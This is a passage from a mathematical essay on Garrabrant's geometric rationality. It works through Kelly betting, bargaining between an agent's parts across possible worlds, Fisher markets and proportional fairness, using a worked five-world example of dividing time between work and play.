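| Maximise expected wealth | $100 | $200 | $0 | $120 | $0 |
| Maximise the geometric mean | $20 | $120 | $80 | $104 | about $102 |

Under the first method, the likelier self takes everything. Under the second, it is as if the heads self owns $60 and bets all of it on heads, while the tails self owns $40 and bets all of it on tails. Forty dollars on each side cancel out, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads. This is Kelly betting, which gamblers and investors know from a different argument, about what happens over many bets. Someone who bets everything on heads ten times in a row has expected wealth of about $619, but they end up with nothing unless every toss lands heads, which has a 0.6% chance of happening. Garrabrant's argument applies even to a single toss, because it concerns what one potential self may take from another.

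Fixed ownership isn't quite enough when bets are costly. Suppose each winning dollar earns only 95 cents. If the selves bet separately, the heads self ends with $117 and the tails self with $78. They have wasted money by betting against each other, so Garrabrant has them bargain over a joint bet instead. The geometric mean is largest with a single stake of about $17.89 on heads, which still gives the heads self $117 but leaves the tails self with about $82.11.

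Expected-utility theorists can recommend the same $20 bet without mentioning stakeholders, by supposing that money has diminishing returns and that its utility is the logarithm of wealth. The two approaches recommend different stakes if each self already has such a utility function. With a utility of ln(1 + wealth), an ordinary expected-utility maximizer still stakes about $20, but an agent that multiplies the selves' utilities stakes only about $17, because multiplying adds to the caution already in the utility function. Garrabrant considers this extra caution and isn't sure he would endorse it.

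The bet also doesn't show that potential selves have claims. Someone who denies that they do will say that the tails self is less likely, that the expected value already accounts for its 40% probability, and that the gamble was a good one even if it lost. The argument does show that adding utilities can allow one possible future to take everything from another, and it should persuade people who already think this is wrong.

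### Where the logarithm goes

The betting example is a small case of a wish divided by world. Let pᵢ be the prior probability of world i and uᵢ the utility that some wish with weight w gets there. Suppose first that the wish is nonlocal and concerns the expected total over all worlds. It is then a single part with utility E[u] = p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ, and its contribution to ln G is

w ln(p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ) = w ln E[u].

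Now suppose the agent splits the wish into one part for each world and divides the weight in proportion to the prior, so that the part for world i has weight wpᵢ. Together these parts contribute

wp₁ ln u₁ + … + wpₙ ln uₙ = w E[ln u].

Garrabrant's five play parts with weight 1/15 each are the case in which w is 1/3 and the five worlds are equally likely. An agent with wishes of both kinds maximises

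ln G = Σ w ln E[u] (over the nonlocal wishes) + Σ w E[ln u] (over the wishes split by world).

A nonlocal wish thus contributes the logarithm of its expected utility, while a split wish contributes the expected logarithm of its utility. The second is never larger than the first, and they are equal only when the wish gets the same utility in every world with positive probability. Suppose that, across two equally likely worlds, one plan gives 5 hours of play in each, and another gives 1 hour in the first and 11 in the second. For a nonlocal wish, the plans score ln 5 ≈ 1.61 and ln 6 ≈ 1.79, so the uneven plan is better. For a split wish, they score 1.61 and (ln 1 + ln 11)/2 ≈ 1.20, so the even plan is better.

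The difference comes from how much a little extra play counts. For a nonlocal wish, a small gain in world i adds wpᵢ/E[u] per unit. This is the same in all equally likely worlds, so the agent can move play to whichever of them makes it easiest to provide. For a split wish, the gain adds wpᵢ/uᵢ per unit. An extra minute in a world with 1 hour of play counts about ten times as much as in an equally likely world with 10 hours, and its value grows without limit as play in a world approaches zero.

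In the coin example, a nonlocal wish for money has the score ln(100 + 0.2x), which increases with the stake x, so the agent bets everything. If the wish is split between heads and tails, the agent bets $20. Both scores use the same prior, but the first applies it to the money inside the logarithm and the second to the separate logarithms for heads and tails, as weights.

When a wish is split across worlds, some chance still belongs inside the logarithm. If an agent rolls a die to decide whether to play tonight, the part for this world judges the policy by its expected hours of play, as Nash's utilities require. The agent takes this expectation first, then the logarithm, and then the average over worlds. It must therefore decide whether an uncertainty is about which world it is in or about what will happen within that world. If the bettor treats the coin flip as chance within one world, a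 single self faces both outcomes and stakes the whole $100.

### Types of a bargainer as parties

Economists had divided a single bargainer into several parties fifty years before Garrabrant did. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, studied negotiations in which each side may know things that the other doesn't. A type is one possible state of a bargainer's private knowledge. Only one type of each bargainer actually exists, but the solution gives all of them a place in the product. In the version that de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, set out, the two sides choose the contract that maximises

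Π E[xᵢ | tᵢ]^p(tᵢ),

where the product runs over both bargainers i and all their types tᵢ. E[xᵢ | tᵢ] is the utility that bargainer i expects on learning that it is type tᵢ, and p(tᵢ) is the probability of that type. The logarithm of this product has the same form as the contribution of a split wish, with types in place of worlds. Whatever a type doesn't know stays inside the logarithm as an expectation. A nonlocal part corresponds to a bargainer with only one type.

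One of Harsanyi and Selten's axioms helps explain why the weights should be probabilities. As Treutlein presents it, replacing a type with two identical types that share its probability must not change what anyone gets. Suppose one type has probability 2/3 and another has probability 1/3. The first is equivalent to two identical types with probability 1/3 each, so if equally likely types count equally, it must have twice the second's weight. The same reasoning supports weighting worlds in proportion to their prior probabilities, since otherwise an agent could change its policy by describing one world as two.

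De Clippel and colleagues illustrate the solution with a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier who must agree in advance on how to share profits. The manufacturer's components and the supplier's chip may each be old or new, and all four combinations are equally likely. Profits are $12 million with old components and either chip, $9 million with new components and an old chip, and $15 million if both are new. The manufacturer's utility is its income. The supplier is risk-averse, and its utility is the square root of its income in millions. Applying Nash's product to each combination separately always gives the supplier a third of the profit, so its income depends on components it can't observe. Harsanyi and Selten's solution gives the supplier $4 million in every case. A rival solution by Roger Myerson pays it $3.5 million for an old chip and $4.5 million for a new one.

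| Solution | Supplier's income with old chip | Supplier's income with new chip | Supplier's expected utility before it knows its chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's product in each case alone | $4m or $3m | $4m or $5m | 1.992 |
| Harsanyi and Selten | $4m | $4m | 2 |
| Myerson | $3.5m | $4.5m | 1.996 |

The manufacturer expects $8 million under all three solutions, whichever components it has. Compared with applying Nash's product to each case separately, Myerson's solution is slightly better for both types of supplier. Harsanyi and Selten's solution moves income from the lucky type, which has the new chip, to the unlucky type, which has the old one. The old-chip type does better than under Nash's product, and the new-chip type's utility falls from about 2.12 to 2.

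De Clippel and colleagues also find evidence against Harsanyi and Selten's solution as a prediction. In their model, each side proposes a contract, then either accepts the other's terms or insists on its own and risks a breakdown. As that risk approaches zero, the efficient agreements they study converge on Myerson's solution under mild conditions. But these bargainers already know their own types, and a supplier with a new chip has no reason to help the supplier it might have been. An updateless agent is like a supplier that doesn't yet know which chip it has. For such a supplier, the last column of the table slightly favours Harsanyi and Selten's solution, at least in this example.

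### How finely to divide an agent

When utilities are multiplied, the way an agent groups its parts in some cases makes no difference to the total bet. Garrabrant adds a second bettor to the coin example, who also has $100 but gives tails a 90% chance. Under the geometric rule, she stakes $80 on tails while you stake $20 on heads, a net bet of $60 on tails. A third person with $200 who trusts both of you equally gives tails a 65% chance and stakes the same $60 on tails. If all three had maximised expected wealth, your two bets would have cancelled out, while the third person would have put $200 on tails. Garrabrant sees the matching bets under the geometric rule as an advantage of multiplying, since nobody can gain influence by redrawing the boundaries of a group.

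The result depends on fair odds on both sides of the bet, and it doesn't always hold when groups bargain. Suppose two teams each score a policy by the product of their members' gains. Policy X scores 4 for each team, and policy Y scores 2 for one and 9 for the other. If everyone bargains together, Y wins because 2 × 9 is more than 4 × 4. But if each team could score 1 without the other and the teams bargain over what they gain beyond that, X wins because 3 × 3 is more than 1 × 8.

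Dividing an agent very finely can also prevent it from pursuing anything efficiently. Suppose an agent has ten equally weighted parts that each want a different good, and it can gather only one good at a time. The geometric mean of the parts' utilities is largest when the agent spends a tenth of its time on each good, even if it could gather one of them a thousand times faster than the rest. Garrabrant recognises this danger and wants agents to keep some groups of wishes within which they add utilities instead of multiplying them. Where such a group ends is a matter of judgement with practical effects. For example, if an agent split its wish to play by evening as well as by world, it could never skip one evening's games to finish urgent work, because that evening's part would get zero utility and make the whole product zero.

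## How is effort divided among worlds?

Garrabrant applies his coalition of game-playing parts to an example with five equally likely worlds. In each world the agent can press one button to play a game for a moment, or another that has a tiny chance of saving the world. That chance is ε in world 1, 2ε in world 2 and so on up to 5ε in world 5, so the worlds have leverage 1 to 5. A policy consists of five numbers, x₁ to x₅, where xᵢ is the share of its time the agent spends working in world i. It spends the remaining 1 − xᵢ on leisure. The weights are still 2/3 for saving the world and 1/3 for playing games.

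As long as the chance of success stays small, it grows almost in proportion to the time spent working, so we can measure the good done over all five worlds by

S = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄ + 5x₅,

and the total leisure is

L = 5 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅).

An agent that always worked would do 15 units of good, and one that always played would have 5 units of leisure. Garrabrant multiplies the world-saving part's utility by 10^(10^100), but this doesn't affect the division of effort, because the choice that maximizes a weighted geometric mean doesn't depend on the units of each utility.

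### Bargaining in each world alone

Suppose first that the parts bargain in each world separately. A world's leverage changes only the unit for measuring the good done there, so the parts divide the time by weight, as in the 12-hour day. The agent therefore works two thirds of the time in every world. This policy, the separate split, produces 10 units of good and leaves 5/3 units of leisure.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, prove a general result of this kind. The parties are the moral theories an agent is unsure between, each weighted by the agent's credence in it. If two theories rank two options in opposite order, and each theory's gains are measured relative to the option it ranks lower, the bargain gives each option a share equal to the weight of the theory that prefers it. By both theories' standards, this outcome is as good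 as choosing one theory at random, with probability equal to its weight, and following it.

By this measure, working for two thirds of every day is as good as tossing a weighted coin each morning to decide whether to work or play games all day. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people see such choices as equivalent. A donor who wants to split a sum between poverty relief and animal welfare would probably be less happy to let a coin toss decide which cause gets all of it. Someone who likewise prefers to split each day between work and games has diminishing returns to leisure within a day. The calculations below count every hour equally, so they would need adjusting for such a person.

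### When both parts care about every world

In this example, the world-saving part proposes working where leverage is high and playing elsewhere, which gives work shares of (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). The agent works in 60% of worlds, slightly less than two thirds, yet it does 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 units of good instead of 10. Total leisure rises from 5/3 to 2. If both parts care only about totals over all the worlds, both should accept.

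This is also the best policy for such an agent. For any given amount of leisure, the agent does the most good by playing first in world 1, where an hour of play reduces the good it does by the least, then in world 2 and so on. It chooses its total leisure by maximising S^(2/3) × L^(1/3), which is highest when S²L is highest.

| All leisure is in | S | L | S²L |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 14 | 1 | 196 |
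| Worlds 1 and 2 | 12 | 2 | 288 |
| Worlds 1 to 3 | 9 | 3 | 243 |

Policies between these rows do no better than the middle one. Starting from S = 12 and L = 2, suppose the agent moves a small amount of time, d, from play to work in world 2. The extra good adds (2/3) × 2d/12 = d/9 to the logarithm of the mean, but the lost leisure subtracts (1/3) × d/2 = d/6, so the logarithm falls. Moving d from work to play in world 3 subtracts (2/3) × 3d/12 = d/6 and adds d/6, so at first the two effects cancel. As the agent plays more there, though, each further hour of play is worth less and each further hour of work is worth more, so this move also lowers the logarithm. Because the logarithm of the mean is a concave function of the work shares, a policy that no small change can improve is the best one.

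World 3 is therefore on the border. With a world-saving weight of 0.6 instead of 2/3, the agent would play for two fifths of its time in world 3. A slightly higher weight would change nothing, because the same calculation gives (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) for every weight from 2/3 to 3/4. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a similar insensitivity. If three options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two theories, bargaining selects the middle option whenever the first theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7.

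### One game-playing part for each world

Now suppose that the wish to play is local. Five game-playing parts, each with weight 1/15, have the utilities 1 − x₁ to 1 − x₅. The wish to save the world is still nonlocal, with weight 10/15. The agent maximises

S^(10/15) × (1 − x₁)^(1/15) × (1 − x₂)^(1/15) × … × (1 − x₅)^(1/15).

The previous policy now scores zero, because it leaves the parts in worlds 3, 4 and 5 with no leisure. Garrabrant's solution is xᵢ = (i − 1)/i, which gives work shares of (0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5).

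His proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The geometric mean of a list of numbers that are zero or more is never greater than their ordinary average, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. The quantity to maximise is the geometric mean of fifteen numbers, since S counts ten times and each game-playing part's utility counts once. Multiplying the five leisure terms by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 multiplies the whole mean by a constant, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The fifteen numbers are then

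- S, ten times over;
- 10(1 − x₁), 20(1 − x₂), 30(1 − x₃), 40(1 − x₄) and 50(1 − x₅).

The last five numbers add up to 10 × (15 − S) = 150 − 10S, because 15 − S is the good that the agent gives up by playing. The ten copies of S add up to 10S, so the total is 150 and the average is 10 under every policy. The geometric mean cannot exceed the average, and it reaches 10 only if every number equals 10. For world i this requires 10i(1 − xᵢ) = 10, so leisure there must be 1/i. The good done is then S = 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so the other ten numbers also equal 10.

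The proof treats one part with weight 10/15 as ten identical parts with weight 1/15 each. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that this treatment of weights is general for two bargainers, because the solutions that satisfy all of Nash's conditions except symmetry are exactly those produced by applying Nash's symmetric solution to copies of the players. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an exposition of Garrabrant's ideas, compares the weights to shareholders' votes, where a shareholder with ten votes contributes ten identical factors to the product.

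Compared with the separate split, the agent works less in worlds 1 and 2, the same amount in world 3, and more in worlds 4 and 5. The parts that want to play in worlds 4 and 5 always get some time, but less than a third of it. This may count as exploiting them.

### When there is nothing to trade

The wish to save the world might instead be local, meaning that someone wants only their own world saved, whichever world it is. The world-saving part then splits into five parts, each with weight 2/15, with utilities x₁, 2x₂, 3x₃, 4x₄ and 5x₅.

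If the wish to play is local too, the product breaks up into one factor for each world,

(i·xᵢ)^(2/15) × (1 − xᵢ)^(1/15),

and the agent can maximise each factor without looking at the others. Each is highest at xᵢ = 2/3. No part cares about what happens in another world, so no part has anything to gain from an agreement between worlds.

If only the world-saving wish is local, a single game-playing part remains, and it would exchange an hour's play in one world for an hour's play in another. An extra moment of work in world i adds (2/15)/xᵢ to the logarithm of the mean and subtracts (1/3)/L, which is the same in every world. The work shares must therefore all be equal. If the common share is x, then L = 5(1 − x), and the condition (2/15)/x = (1/3)/(5(1 − x)) again gives x = 2/3. The game-playing part would agree to move its leisure to world 1, but the part that wants world 5 saved has nothing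 to offer the part that wants world 1 saved. Leverage does not affect the result because it only changes the unit in which each local part measures its success.

| World-saving wish | Game-playing wish | Work shares in worlds 1 to 5 | Total good | Total leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal | Nonlocal | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Nonlocal | Local | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 10 | 137/60 ≈ 2.28 |
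| Local | Nonlocal | 2/3 in every world | 10 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| Local | Local | 2/3 in every world | 10 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |

An updateful agent that observed its world and then let its parts bargain would also work two thirds of the time, whatever it observed, so updateless and updateful agents behave alike in the last two rows. They differ in this example only if the agent cares about saving worlds other than its own and leverage is unequal. With equal leverage, every row would give 2/3.

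Local leisure makes the agent less efficient. In the second row, the agent has 137/60 units of leisure and does 10 units of good. If it could put all of that leisure where it displaces the least good, it would play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and for 17/60 of the time in world 3, and it would do 11.15 units of good. Leaving some play in every world therefore reduces the good it does by 1.15 units.

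### Why the amount of good stays the same

Trade between worlds doesn't help the world-saving part once the wish to play is local, even though that part proposed the trade. The second row has exactly as much good as the separate split, and only the leisure changes.

The Fisher market, a model Irving Fisher introduced in 1891, explains this. Each buyer has a fixed budget that is worthless outside the market. Buyers spend their money on whatever gives them the most utility per dollar, and prices settle at the level where everything sells. *Matching Markets* (Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria, 2021) sets out a theorem of Eisenberg and Gale about these markets. When each buyer's utility is proportional to the amounts they receive, as it is here, the market's equilibrium is the allocation that maximises the geometric mean of the buyers' utilities, weighted by their budgets. *Approximating Competitive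 Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) calls this mean "Nash welfare".

In the five-world example, the parts of the agent are the buyers, their weights are their budgets, and the goods are the agent's time in each world. The equilibrium with local game-playing parts is as follows.

| World | Price of all the time | Game-playing part spends | Leisure it buys | World-saving part spends | Good done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
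| 1 | 1/15 | 1/15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 1/15 | 1/2 | 1/15 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 1/15 | 1/3 | 2/15 | 2 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 1/15 | 1/4 | 3/15 | 3 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 1/15 | 1/5 | 4/15 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 1/3 | 137/60 | 2/3 | 10 |

The world-saving part will buy time in several worlds only if a unit of good costs the same in each. Time in world 5 must therefore cost five times as much as time in world 1. The budgets add up to 1 and together buy time that could do 15 units of good, so each unit costs 1/15. With a budget of 2/3, the world-saving part can buy 10 units, two thirds of the total. It gets the same amount under the separate split, where it has two thirds of the time in every world.

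Each game-playing part has 1/15 to spend and wants only time in its own world. Under the bargain across worlds, it gets as much time as could have done one unit of good, whatever the leverage there. Under the separate split, the time given to leisure could have done 1/3 of a unit of good in world 1 and 5/3 in world 5. The bargain evens out the good forgone across worlds but leaves the total at 5. Giving up one unit of good frees a whole day for leisure in world 1 but only a fifth of a day in world 5, so total leisure rises under the bargain.

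When the wish to play is nonlocal, its single buyer buys time where it is cheapest, spending its whole budget of 1/3 on worlds 1 and 2 at 1/6 each. The world-saving part would have paid only 1/18 for all the time in world 1 and 2/18 for world 2. Because the other buyer's money goes to those worlds, the world-saving part gets worlds 3, 4 and 5 at 1/18 per unit of good instead of 1/15, and its 2/3 buys 12 units. This gain in good over the separate split depends on the game-playing part being willing to accept time in any world.

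### The general formula

The same reasoning applies to any number of worlds with any prior. Let world i have probability pᵢ and leverage cᵢ, so the mean leverage is C = p₁c₁ + … + pₙcₙ. The nonlocal wish to do good has weight a. The agent divides the remaining weight, 1 − a, among local game-playing parts in proportion to the prior, so the part for world i has weight (1 − a)pᵢ. The expected good is W = p₁c₁x₁ + … + pₙcₙxₙ.

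A little more work in world i adds apᵢcᵢ/W per unit to the logarithm of the weighted geometric mean and subtracts (1 − a)pᵢ/(1 − xᵢ). At the best policy these are equal wherever the agent divides its time. The probability pᵢ cancels, which leaves

cᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = (1 − a)W/a.

The left side is the good that the agent gives up to leisure in world i, and the right side is the same for all worlds. If we average over the worlds, the left side becomes C − W. Solving C − W = (1 − a)W/a gives W = aC, and therefore

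leisure in world i = 1 − xᵢ = (1 − a)C/cᵢ.

In Garrabrant's example, a = 2/3 and C = 3, so leisure is 1/cᵢ, as he found. Doubling a world's leverage relative to the mean halves the leisure there. The expected good, aC, is the same as if the agent worked for a share a of its time in every world. Expected leisure is 1 − a times the average of C/cᵢ. That average is at least 1, so expected leisure is at least 1 − a, with equality only when all the worlds have the same leverage.

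The formula holds only if it never allocates more than the total time available, so (1 − a)C must be at most the smallest leverage. The five-world example just meets this condition, since both quantities equal 1.

### When some worlds are all play

Suppose the two wishes have equal weight in the five-world example. The formula then gives leisure of 1.5/cᵢ, which is 1.5 times the available time in world 1, so the agent plays full time there. To find the rest of the policy, we remove world 1 and its game-playing part and apply the formula again. The world-saving part has weight 1/2 and the four remaining game-playing parts have 1/10 each. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 5/9 for saving the world and 4/9 in total for play. The mean leverage of the remaining worlds is 3.5, so leisure in each is (4/9 × 3.5)/cᵢ, or about 1.56/cᵢ. The work shares in worlds 1 to 5 are roughly (0, 0.22, 0.48, 0.61,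 0.69).

Total good is now 14 × 5/9 ≈ 7.8, more than the 7.5 the separate split would produce. In the market, the part that plays in world 1 has a budget of 1/10 and can spend it only there, so it bids the price above what the world-saving part would pay. Because it can't bid on the other worlds, their prices are slightly lower. If leaving out one world pushes leisure above 1 in another, the agent leaves out that second world too and repeats the calculation.

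Garrabrant says he chose leverage rising steadily from 1 to 5 for simplicity and that it isn't the best model. Suppose instead that leverage is 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, with the original weights. The agent then plays all the time in the first three worlds, and works about 8% of the time in the fourth and 91% in the fifth. Averaged over the five worlds, it works only a fifth of the time, although saving the world has two thirds of the weight. It still does about 82% of all the good it could do, compared with 67% under the separate split. So an agent whose leverage varies enormously between worlds should expect to play in most of them and work very hard in a few.

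Even then, leisure in a world can't fall below a minimum. If world 5 had so much leverage that the others hardly mattered, the world-saving part would put its whole weight of 10/15 into the contest for time there. The local game-playing part, with a weight of 1/15, would still keep 1/11 of the time. This minimum shrinks as the number of worlds rises. With a thousand equally likely worlds, each game-playing part has a weight of 1/3,000 and is guaranteed only 1/2,001 of the time in its world.

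### Which worlds belong to the bargain?

Because the formula contains the mean leverage C, what the agent does in one world depends on which other worlds the bargain includes. If the agent had already learned that it was in world 4 or 5 when its parts began to bargain, the mean leverage would be 4.5 instead of 3, and the agent would work 5/8 of the time in world 4 and 7/10 in world 5. Bargaining over all five worlds raises these shares to 3/4 and 4/5. Including worlds 1 and 2, where the agent has little or no work to do, therefore increases its work in worlds 4 and 5.

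Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this kind of dependence a serious defect of bargaining. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, under which the choice of donation matters far more, and in common-sense morality, under which the choice about killing matters far more. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each. If they bargain over both together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce the risk of extinction. Each theory's expected utility is 0 with the two coin tosses and 9 with the joint bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that nobody can bargain over every decision at once, and that any smaller grouping is arbitrary.

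An updateless agent chooses one policy for all the worlds in its prior, so the prior determines which worlds take part. To divide effort among them, the agent still needs at least an estimate of its mean leverage over every world it might have been in, which is difficult to get in practice. If a few worlds with enormous leverage dominate the mean, a small error in their probabilities changes the policy everywhere else.

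Describing one world as two makes no difference as long as the weights of the game-playing parts follow the prior. But suppose the agent lists world 5 as two worlds with probability 1/10 each, one with a red door and one with a blue door, and gives all six parts an equal weight of 1/18. Leisure in each version of world 5 then rises from 1/5 to 1/3, and leisure in world 1 falls from all of the time to 5/6. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski similarly suggests weighting each value hypothesis by its probability, because the solution then depends less on how the agent divides up its prior.

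## When is one part of the agent exploited?

Exploitation here means sacrificing one part of an agent to the others without return. Losses to an outside trader are a separate problem, the money pump. When the agent bargains across all five worlds, the part that wants to play in world 5 gets to play there a fifth of the time. If the parts bargained separately in each world, it would get a third. The bargain across worlds also increases play in worlds 1 and 2, but that doesn't compensate this part, which cares only about world 5. It isn't obvious how large a loss must be to count as exploitation, or what to measure it against.

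Garrabrant uses the word "exploit" in two ways. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, it means maximising a total without regard to whether everyone in a group gets some of it. This describes how an agent chooses, so an agent that adds up its parts' utilities exploits them even if they all happen to end up with something. Garrabrant doesn't always object to exploitation, and in places he endorses his own subagents exploiting each other.

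In the five-world example, he looks at the outcome instead. If the agent worked all the time in one of the worlds, he would take that as a sign that it was exploiting the wish to play there, because that wish concerns only that world.

### Getting nothing in one's own world

By this criterion, an agent exploits a local part if it gives the part nothing in that part's world when it could have given it something. In a world without electricity, a part that wants to play video games gets nothing under any policy, so it isn't exploited. But it makes every product zero, so the agent can't rank its policies unless it leaves that part out of the bargain. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017), a study of voting over mixtures of public projects, likewise leaves out voters who dislike every option.

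The agent never works in world 1, but this doesn't exploit the world-saving part, whose utility is the total good done in all five worlds. Suppose the agent instead worked half the time in world 1 and a tenth less of the time in world 5. The total good would still be 10, so the world-saving part would gain nothing. Leisure would fall from 1 to 1/2 in world 1 and rise from 1/5 to 3/10 in world 5. This would lower the product of the leisure shares, which is the agent's own measure of how well the play parts do, by a quarter. If the wish to save the world were local, however, the original timetable would exploit the part that wants world 1 saved. Whether a part is exploited therefore depends on what it cares about as well as on the hours worked.

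An agent that maximises the weighted geometric mean always meets this criterion if it can divide its time freely. The product is zero whenever a part gets nothing, and the agent can avoid this by spending an equal share of its time on each part's favourite policy.

The argument fails if the agent can't divide its time. Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, describe two people with two options, each of which benefits only one of them, so one person gets nothing whatever they choose. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, point out that a lottery can be fair in expected utility even though its result is not. If an agent in world 5 drew lots once, with a one in five chance of playing for the rest of its life, the part that wants to play there would have the same expected leisure as under the bargain, but a four in five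 chance of never playing.

### How much each part can count on

One second of play in a lifetime is more than nothing, so the criterion by itself permits almost any sacrifice. The geometric mean gives the parts more than that. Let π* be the policy it selects and π any other policy. Then

w₁ · u₁(π)/u₁(π*) + … + wₖ · uₖ(π)/uₖ(π*) ≤ 1.

To prove this, suppose the agent follows π for a small share t of its time and π* for the rest. If utility is proportional to time, part j's utility changes by a proportion t × (uⱼ(π)/uⱼ(π*) − 1). A small proportional change in one part's utility changes the logarithm of the geometric mean by that proportion times the part's weight. The weights sum to 1, so the total change is about t times the amount by which the left side of the inequality exceeds 1. If the left side exceeded 1, a small enough t would raise the geometric mean, which is impossible because π*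 already has the highest one. Aziz and colleagues use the version for n equal voters, in which the ratios add up to at most n.

No term on the left is negative, so no single term can exceed 1. Taking π to be the policy that is best for part j shows that part j gets at least its weight times its best possible result. In the five-world example, the world-saving part is guaranteed two thirds of 15, which is 10, and gets exactly that. Each play part is guaranteed 1/15 of the time in its world and gets between 1/5 and all of it. By this measure, the world-saving part does worst, since it is the only part that gets no more than its guaranteed minimum.

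The play parts have a higher minimum than their weights suggest. Let the world-saving part have weight a, and compare π* with a policy of playing all the time in every world. Under that policy the world-saving part gets zero and every play part gets 1. If ℓᵢ is the leisure in world i under π* and wᵢ is the weight of the play part there, the inequality becomes

w₁/ℓ₁ + w₂/ℓ₂ + … + wₙ/ℓₙ ≤ 1.

Now take one world, whose play part has weight w and leisure ℓ. Leisure can't exceed 1 anywhere, so the other play parts contribute at least their own weights, which sum to 1 − a − w. This leaves w/ℓ ≤ w + a, and therefore

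ℓ ≥ w/(w + a).

With weights of 1/15 and 10/15, this gives the minimum of 1/11 found earlier for world 5.

If the play parts' weights follow the prior, the same inequality keeps expected leisure at 1 − a or more. This holds even when the agent plays full time in some worlds, a case the earlier formula for leisure doesn't cover. But high average leisure doesn't help a part that wants to play in world 5.

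### Coalitions and public budgets

Similar guarantees appear in research on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects to fund. One project can benefit many residents, much as one policy can serve several parts of an agent. Fain and colleagues give an example from Durham, North Carolina, where voters in 2016 considered a new school, a larger library, a renovated community college and an improved museum. They imagine that the city can afford two of the four, and that slightly more than half the voters want the school and the library while nearly all the others want the college and the museum. Funding the projects with the most votes would leave almost half the voters with nothing they wanted.

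Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, measure fairness by the core, an idea from game theory. An allocation is in the core if no group of voters could make all its members better off by taking a share of the budget in proportion to its numbers and spending it as it liked. For a group of one, this means that each voter does at least as well as they would by spending an equal share of the budget as they liked. For the group of all voters, it means that no other allocation is better for everyone. The core gives a small minority less than a rule that helps the worst-off voter as much as possible. If all but one of n voters want one project and the last voter wants another, the second project gets 1/n of the money under the core and half under the other rule.

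In an agent made of parts, a coalition's share is its total weight, v. If the coalition controlled that share of the agent's time and followed policy π, part j would get v × uⱼ(π). Suppose every member did at least as well this way as under π*, and one did better. Each ratio uⱼ(π)/uⱼ(π*) would then be at least 1/v, and one would be higher. The members' terms in the inequality would add up to more than v × 1/v = 1, which is impossible. The policy with the highest geometric mean is therefore in the core.

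In the five-world example, the play parts in worlds 4 and 5 have a combined weight of 2/15, so together they could each play for 2/15 of the time, which is less than the 1/4 and 1/5 they already have. The play part in world 5 could instead join the world-saving part, and together they would control 11/15 of the time. If they spent 3/11 of their time in world 5 on play and all the rest of their time on work, the agent would do 10 units of good and have leisure of 1/5 in world 5. This is exactly what they get now, so they have no reason to leave.

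An allocation that satisfies the inequality is called proportionally fair in this literature. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) covers voters with unequal budgets, who correspond to parts with unequal weights. It also shows that an allocation close to the highest product is close to proportionally fair and close to the core. This helps an agent that can't find the best policy exactly. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) connects the product to Lindahl equilibrium, in which each person faces their own prices for public goods and everyone would choose to buy the same allocation at those prices. When utilities are linear, the lotteries that maximise the product are exactly the ones that such prices support.

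According to *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024), maximising the product is the only rule known to satisfy both the core and average fair share. Average fair share requires that voters who all approve of some project do at least as well, on average, as if they had spent their share of the budget on it. The play parts have a combined weight of 1/3 and would all approve of playing everywhere, so their average leisure should be at least 1/3. It is about 0.46.

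These results depend on utility being proportional to time or money. Fain and colleagues (2016) show that when returns diminish, the allocation with the highest product can be far from the core. A guaranteed share of utility can also amount to a much smaller share of time. In the 12-hour day, suppose the play part, with weight 1/3, values h hours of play at √h instead of h. The geometric mean then allows only 2.4 hours of play instead of 4. The part still gets more than a third of its best possible utility, since √2.4 ≈ 1.55 and a third of √12 is about 1.15. But if it owned a third of the day, it would do better to take its four hours and leave.

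The guarantees also assume that the agent describes its parts correctly. Aziz and colleagues show that voters can sometimes gain under the product rule by misreporting what they like. Earlier work they cite showed that no efficient rule can both prevent this and guarantee every voter a fair share. The parts of one person don't lie to each other, but a mistake about leverage can have the same effect. In the five-world example, suppose the agent underestimates how much leverage varies, believing it to be √1, √2, √3, √4 and √5 instead of 1 to 5. By the formula for local leisure, it would then do about 10.3 units of good instead of 10, and total leisure would fall from 2.28 to 1.81.

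### A world with very high leverage

Worlds 4 and 5 are mild cases. Suppose one world has a probability of 0.01 and much higher leverage than the rest, which all have leverage 1. The weights are still 2/3 for saving the world and 1/3 for play, so the play part in the high-leverage world has weight 1/300.

| Leverage in the unusual world | Leisure there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3.6% |
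| 100 | 0.66% |
| 201 or more | 0.50% |

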